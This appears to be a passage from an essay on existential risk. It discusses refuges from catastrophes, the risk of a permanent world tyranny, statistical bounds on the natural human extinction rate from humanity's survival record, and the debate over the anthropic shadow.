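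In another 2015 paper, Nick Beckstead doubts that new shelters would add much. Submarine crews, isolated peoples and the occupants of existing government shelters already have some protection. A new shelter would save humanity only if the catastrophe killed all these groups, spared the shelter and left a world its occupants could live in.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly these conditions reduce the benefit. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a global catastrophe this century, and a 5 per cent chance that it would kill everyone outside the new shelter if no other refuges existed. Suppose also that the people in the shelter have a 50 per cent chance of surviving and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of repopulating the world. The probability that the shelter saves humanity is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 8,000. If submarines and other existing refuges would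 have saved humanity anyway in four out of five of those cases, the new shelter's contribution falls to 1 in 40,000. That could still be worth the money to someone who highly values future generations, but Beckstead argues that the contribution of existing refuges should be subtracted first.

In a 2020 study, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson scored 20 whole island nations as possible refuges from extreme pandemics, using features such as population, remoteness, and supplies of food and energy. Australia scored highest, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. In a later study, they compared how 38 islands would fare if a nuclear war or huge volcanic eruption reduced sunlight. The same three did well, along with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

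A country of millions could keep schools, hospitals and some factories running, which a hundred people underground could not. But it would have to cope without imports. New Zealand, for example, has had no oil refinery since 2022, and its farms and food lorries run on imported diesel. It might produce plenty of food but have trouble delivering it.

How well each refuge works depends on the hazard.

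| Refuge | Disease carried by people | Years of darkness | Hostile actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently staffed shelter | Good protection if nobody brings the disease in | Good until stored food runs out | Some, if the actor cannot find it or break in |
| Submarine | Good for a few months | Poor, since crews carry about three months' food | Good while hidden, but it has to return to land |
| Isolated people | Good if nobody visits | Depends on local fish, game and crops | Little |
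| Large farming island | Good if the border closes in time | Good where farming or fishing can continue | Little, since everyone knows where it is |

American Samoa's quarantine in 1918 is a small precedent for using an island as a refuge from disease. A quarantine would be much less useful against mirror bacteria that could arrive on the wind, and even a sealed shelter would only delay the problem if its occupants eventually had to farm contaminated soil. Surviving a period of darkness would depend mainly on how long it lasted and how much food people could store or grow. In most nuclear winter models, sunlight returns within about ten years.

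Recovery is hardest to protect against a hostile actor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that staffed shelters might help, because their occupants could still act after society had broken down. But a hostile actor could use a public list of the best refuges to choose targets. Several hidden shelters would be harder to eliminate than one, unless an attacker could find all their locations in a single record.

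Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also mention settlements on other planets as a future defence against hazards that cover the whole Earth. A settlement would first have to be able to survive without supplies from Earth. Distance would protect it from a gamma-ray burst only if the burst was narrow enough to miss it, and from a hostile actor only if the actor could not reach it.

### Survivors who cannot recover

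Some catastrophes could leave billions of people alive, with their farms, factories and libraries intact, and still prevent recovery. Bostrom imagines a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make rebellion impossible. A small group might also gain such power by controlling the first superintelligent machine. Such a government could destroy most of what humanity might have become without killing many people, if it permanently prevented them from changing how they lived. Bostrom compares one version to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content.

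Living far apart would give people little protection from a single world government, because it would rule all of them. People in Brazil and Japan, 17,000 kilometres apart, could live under the same police, censors and ban on leaving.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that freer countries helped to undermine past totalitarian states. East Germans, for example, could see on West German television that people there lived better. Under a totalitarian world government, people would have no better-governed country to compare with their own, and no foreign army could free them as the Allies freed the Netherlands. Caplan guessed, without using a model, that there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

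No government has ever ruled the whole world, and many dictatorships have fallen because of quarrels over succession. A regime would need an extremely low failure rate to be permanent. If its probability of falling in any year is *h*, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Chance of falling in a year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

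A world tyranny with even a 1 per cent chance of falling each year would almost certainly end within a few centuries. It would be a very long global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one unless it did irreversible damage before it fell. Bostrom worries that technology could push this yearly chance much lower than it has ever been, by letting rulers detect every conspiracy early or by removing their need for human soldiers who might change sides.

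A refuge outside government control would help only if the regime's rulers did not know about it or could not reach it. Even then, a hundred people in a hidden shelter would have to bring down a government that ruled everyone else, not just wait for the sky to clear or a disease to die out.

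## What humanity's survival so far shows

As far as anyone knows, humanity has never had to recover from a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. It has survived ice ages, plagues and enormous eruptions, which is some reason to expect it to survive future hazards. But this record is good evidence only about hazards like those humans have already survived, and it counts for less if humanity has since become more vulnerable.

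### From 200,000 years to a yearly risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) quantifies this inference, using the length of time humans have survived to estimate the natural risk of extinction. The survival record covers undiscovered hazards as well as known ones, because both have had just as long to kill everyone. Listing every natural hazard and adding up how often each would kill everyone might miss the undiscovered ones.

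Suppose the probability of extinction from natural causes is *μ* in every year. The chance of surviving *T* years in a row is then

(1 − *μ*)ᵀ.

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago, so *T* is at least 200,000.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 1.6 million |
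| 1 in 87,000 | About 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | About 79% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.8% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the yearly risk of human extinction is below 1 in 14,000, because humanity would be extremely unlikely to have survived this long if the risk were that high. They are modestly confident that it is also below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century.

The 10 per cent is the chance that humanity would have survived 200,000 years if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high. What people should conclude also depends on what they believed before. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 is a thousand times more likely to be correct than a risk of 1 in 100 million. After learning that humanity has survived 200,000 years, that person should think the higher risk about 1,600 times less likely than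 the lower one. If the higher risk were 1 in 87,000 instead, the same person should still think it about 100 times more likely. A strong prior belief can therefore outweigh the evidence against a risk of 1 in 87,000, but the evidence against 1 in 14,000 is very hard to outweigh.

A longer record lowers the bounds. Counting from Moroccan fossils about 315,000 years old lowers the looser bound to 1 in 137,000, and counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. The last figure is less convincing because several human species were alive at once for much of that time, so the genus could survive the loss of one, while today only one species remains.

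### Extinct humans and other mammals

Every other human species has died out, and their lifespans give a rough check on the calculation. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), the median species spans about 620,000 years of the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would last only 14,000 years on average, so these lifespans are consistent with the bound. The highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species, a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000, is also within it.

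Potentially fatal natural events are rare. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years, even counting 13 smaller ones along with the five largest.

By one estimate, volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once every 17,000 years. If all of them killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction would be well above the upper bound of 1 in 87,000. But people survived Toba, which was one of these eruptions. For the bound to hold, no more than about one in five of them could cause human extinction.

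The extinction of other human species is also a reason not to rely on a long record of survival. *Homo erectus* survived for several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has so far before it died out. The Neanderthals lived through repeated ice ages, then died out about 40,000 years ago. Researchers still debate the cause, but competition from *Homo sapiens* is a leading explanation. If so, the Neanderthals' survival of cold and hunger for hundreds of thousands of years was little evidence that they could survive that competition.

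### The anthropic shadow

Anyone who studies human history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was, because extinction would have left nobody to study it. This is an observation selection effect, in which people can only collect evidence compatible with their own existence. Humanity's survival so far may therefore be weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows mathematically how survivors can underestimate the risk of catastrophe. The anthropic shadow is the range of catastrophes that people could not find in their own past. In the paper's example, an eruption like Toba has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have the eruption over a million years, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would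 also remain on the 500 planets that had no eruption. So people on 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would find an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high.

The deadlier a type of event is, the more the historical record understates its probability. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the record should give people no confidence about events that nobody could survive.

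Ćirković and colleagues looked for signs of the anthropic shadow in the Earth's impact craters. Their chart of crater sizes and ages has almost no large, recent craters, which is what the shadow would produce, but very large impacts are so rare that few recent ones should exist anyway. A participant in the online discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* replotted the data and saw even less sign of the effect. Ćirković and colleagues also limit their claim to hazards that researchers estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes, and no selection effect hides those.

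Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the reasoning is wrong because it leaves out part of the evidence. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would typically see on a planet whose danger is already known. People on Earth are instead trying to infer the danger from what they see.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a million planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, and another million each have a 1 in 11 chance. As before, people have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption. Then 11 periods pass.

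| | Eruption chance 1 in 2 | Eruption chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

Survivors on the dangerous planets often find just one eruption in their past, far fewer than the five or six they should expect, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But hardly anyone survives on those planets, so a planet whose people find exactly one eruption in 11 periods is about 72 times more likely to be one of the safer planets, where the true rate is 1 in 11, than one of the dangerous ones. The historical frequency is therefore a good guide to the true rate. Thomas compares overlooking how few people survive on the dangerous planets to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

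Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars. Jill would exist even if an eruption had wiped out everyone on Earth, so she could have observed such an eruption. When she learns that people on Earth have survived for a very long time, she can take this as ordinary evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth's history, and Thomas sees no reason why he should reach a different conclusion merely because he is Jack.

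Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Readers tested his argument in the comments on Rose's (2024) forum post, also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The economist Philip Trammell applied the two best-known rules for handling such evidence to a world that lasts at most two years. The risk of extinction after the first year is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and he started by treating these as equally likely. One rule treats a person as a random pick from everyone who ever lives in the real world, and the other gives extra weight to worlds with more people. For someone alive in the second year, both rules lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to about 36 per cent, just as ordinary reasoning about a run of dry days would.

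Lukas Finnveden replied that the rules disagree slightly when there are two planets, with one rule giving 39 per cent and the other 36. He still doubted that any large anthropic shadow exists. Trammell thought the original argument would work only under a rule that nobody seems to have defended.

### Testing the 200,000-year bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their upper bound on the natural extinction rate against the anthropic shadow. They supposed that humans could not study their own past until they had developed something like language, writing or science. If this usually took a long time, any species able to study its survival record might necessarily have a long one.

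Suppose the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 and science took a million years on average to appear. Nearly every species would die out first. The rare exceptions would have developed science unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their histories would be short, whereas humans have a history of at least 200,000 years. Even in this model's worst case, the looser bound on the yearly risk only moves from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the stricter one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

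The test gives a different result if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time were 200,000 years, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, so on this analysis its survival would be no evidence of how high the risk is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed schedule is implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the whole species could presumably have developed earlier than it did.

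Thomas thinks the bound needs no such defence. Even on a fixed schedule, the chance that people reach year 200,000 is (1 − *μ*)^200,000, so the fact that they did is evidence that *μ* is low. How long science takes affects the chance that anyone is studying the question by now, but equally for every value of *μ*, so it cancels out when those values are compared.

His argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on guesses about prehistoric culture, but both arguments leave the bound roughly where it was. The extinction rates of other mammals also suggest a low natural risk, and most of those species could have died out at any time without preventing humans from existing.

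### Hazards with a short record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their bound only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They exclude hazards that earlier humans did not face, such as nuclear weapons and man-made climate change.

A short record of survival rules out little. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 36, humanity would still have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving until now. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 92 per cent, yet at that rate humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so there is no record of surviving them.

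A new danger would also barely show up in the long-term average. If the yearly risk had been zero until a century ago and 1 in 1,000 since then, the average over 200,000 years would be 1 in 2 million. That is below even the lowest bound, but the present risk would be far above it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. They illustrate this by combining the lower end of Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis, a 1 in 3 chance of nuclear war, with an assumption that 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would end in extinction. The extinction risk that year would have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their stricter bound on natural risk. But Kennedy was describing an exceptionally dangerous year, and the 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends much more on judgement than that bound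 does.

### Old hazards in a changed society

The people exposed to natural hazards have changed, even if the hazards have not. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that survival in the distant past reveals little about how modern civilisation would cope with such hazards.

Solar storms are a clear example of a hazard that new technology has made more dangerous. In 1859 one disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often storms of that size reach the Earth range from once a century to once every 500 years, so humans have probably lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them. For nearly all that time the storms did people no harm, because there was no electrical equipment to damage. A similar storm now could disable power grids and satellites, and some studies predict trillions of dollars in losses and a recovery lasting several years. Nobody has studied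 closely whether a larger one could bring down civilisation.

Modern weapons can also make a small natural event more dangerous. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American missile-warning radar, and the military suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum counts seven asteroid impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction. Early humans could ignore an asteroid that exploded harmlessly over the horizon, but Baum worries that someone today might mistake such an explosion for a nuclear strike and retaliate.

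Baum's objection is strongest for civilisational collapse and weaker for extinction. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so for most of humanity's 200,000 years there was none to collapse. Dependence on electricity and trade could greatly increase the number of deaths, but it would make extinction more likely only if it left humanity as a whole less able to survive than a much smaller population of foragers. By Rodriguez's estimate, at least a billion people still live by subsistence farming. Baum imagines a future in which nobody does, in which case a collapse could kill everyone.

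He accepts that a larger and more widespread population may have reduced some risks. He also agrees that, given the long record of human survival, a common natural hazard that nobody could survive is unlikely. His paper gives a reason to be less certain about natural risks, but it does not calculate how large they are now.

Natural pandemics may have changed the most. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that the probability of a very large one is more uncertain than the historical record suggests, because the surviving evidence is selective and the risk changes over time. A disease might have killed every member of an isolated band 100,000 years ago without leaving a trace archaeologists could recognise. The species would have continued, and its survival record would look the same as if the disease had never existed. Today air travel could carry that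 disease around the world. People also have more contact with animal diseases than they used to, partly through factory farms, though they now have medicine and public health services to fight them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could make a natural disease more dangerous. They calculate that for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to multiply the risk by at least 14 on their strictest bound, or by 870 on their most optimistic one. An 870-fold increase is hard to believe, though a 14-fold one is easier to imagine because humans once lived in scattered bands. Even then, the disease would have to reach the last isolated communities to cause extinction.

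According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave a median estimate of 0.05 per cent for extinction by natural pandemic before 2100. That is about 1 in 184,000 a year, which is below the looser bound. Their estimate for an engineered pandemic was 2 per cent, 40 times as high. These figures are opinions from an informal survey.

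How much comfort people can take from past survival therefore depends on both the hazard and the outcome they fear.

| Hazard | Evidence that extinction is unlikely | Evidence that collapse is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby exploding stars | Strong | Strong, since one that killed everyone would have ended the record |
| Large asteroids and eruptions | Strong | Weak |
| Solar storms | Strong | Very weak, since few past societies used electricity |
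| Natural pandemics | Moderate | Weak |
| Nuclear war | Very weak, from 81 years | Very weak |
| Engineered diseases and mirror bacteria | Almost none | Almost none |

For step 4 of the argument, this means that a natural hazard is unlikely to kill everyone in the coming century, but the same record is no reason to dismiss a new hazard that might.
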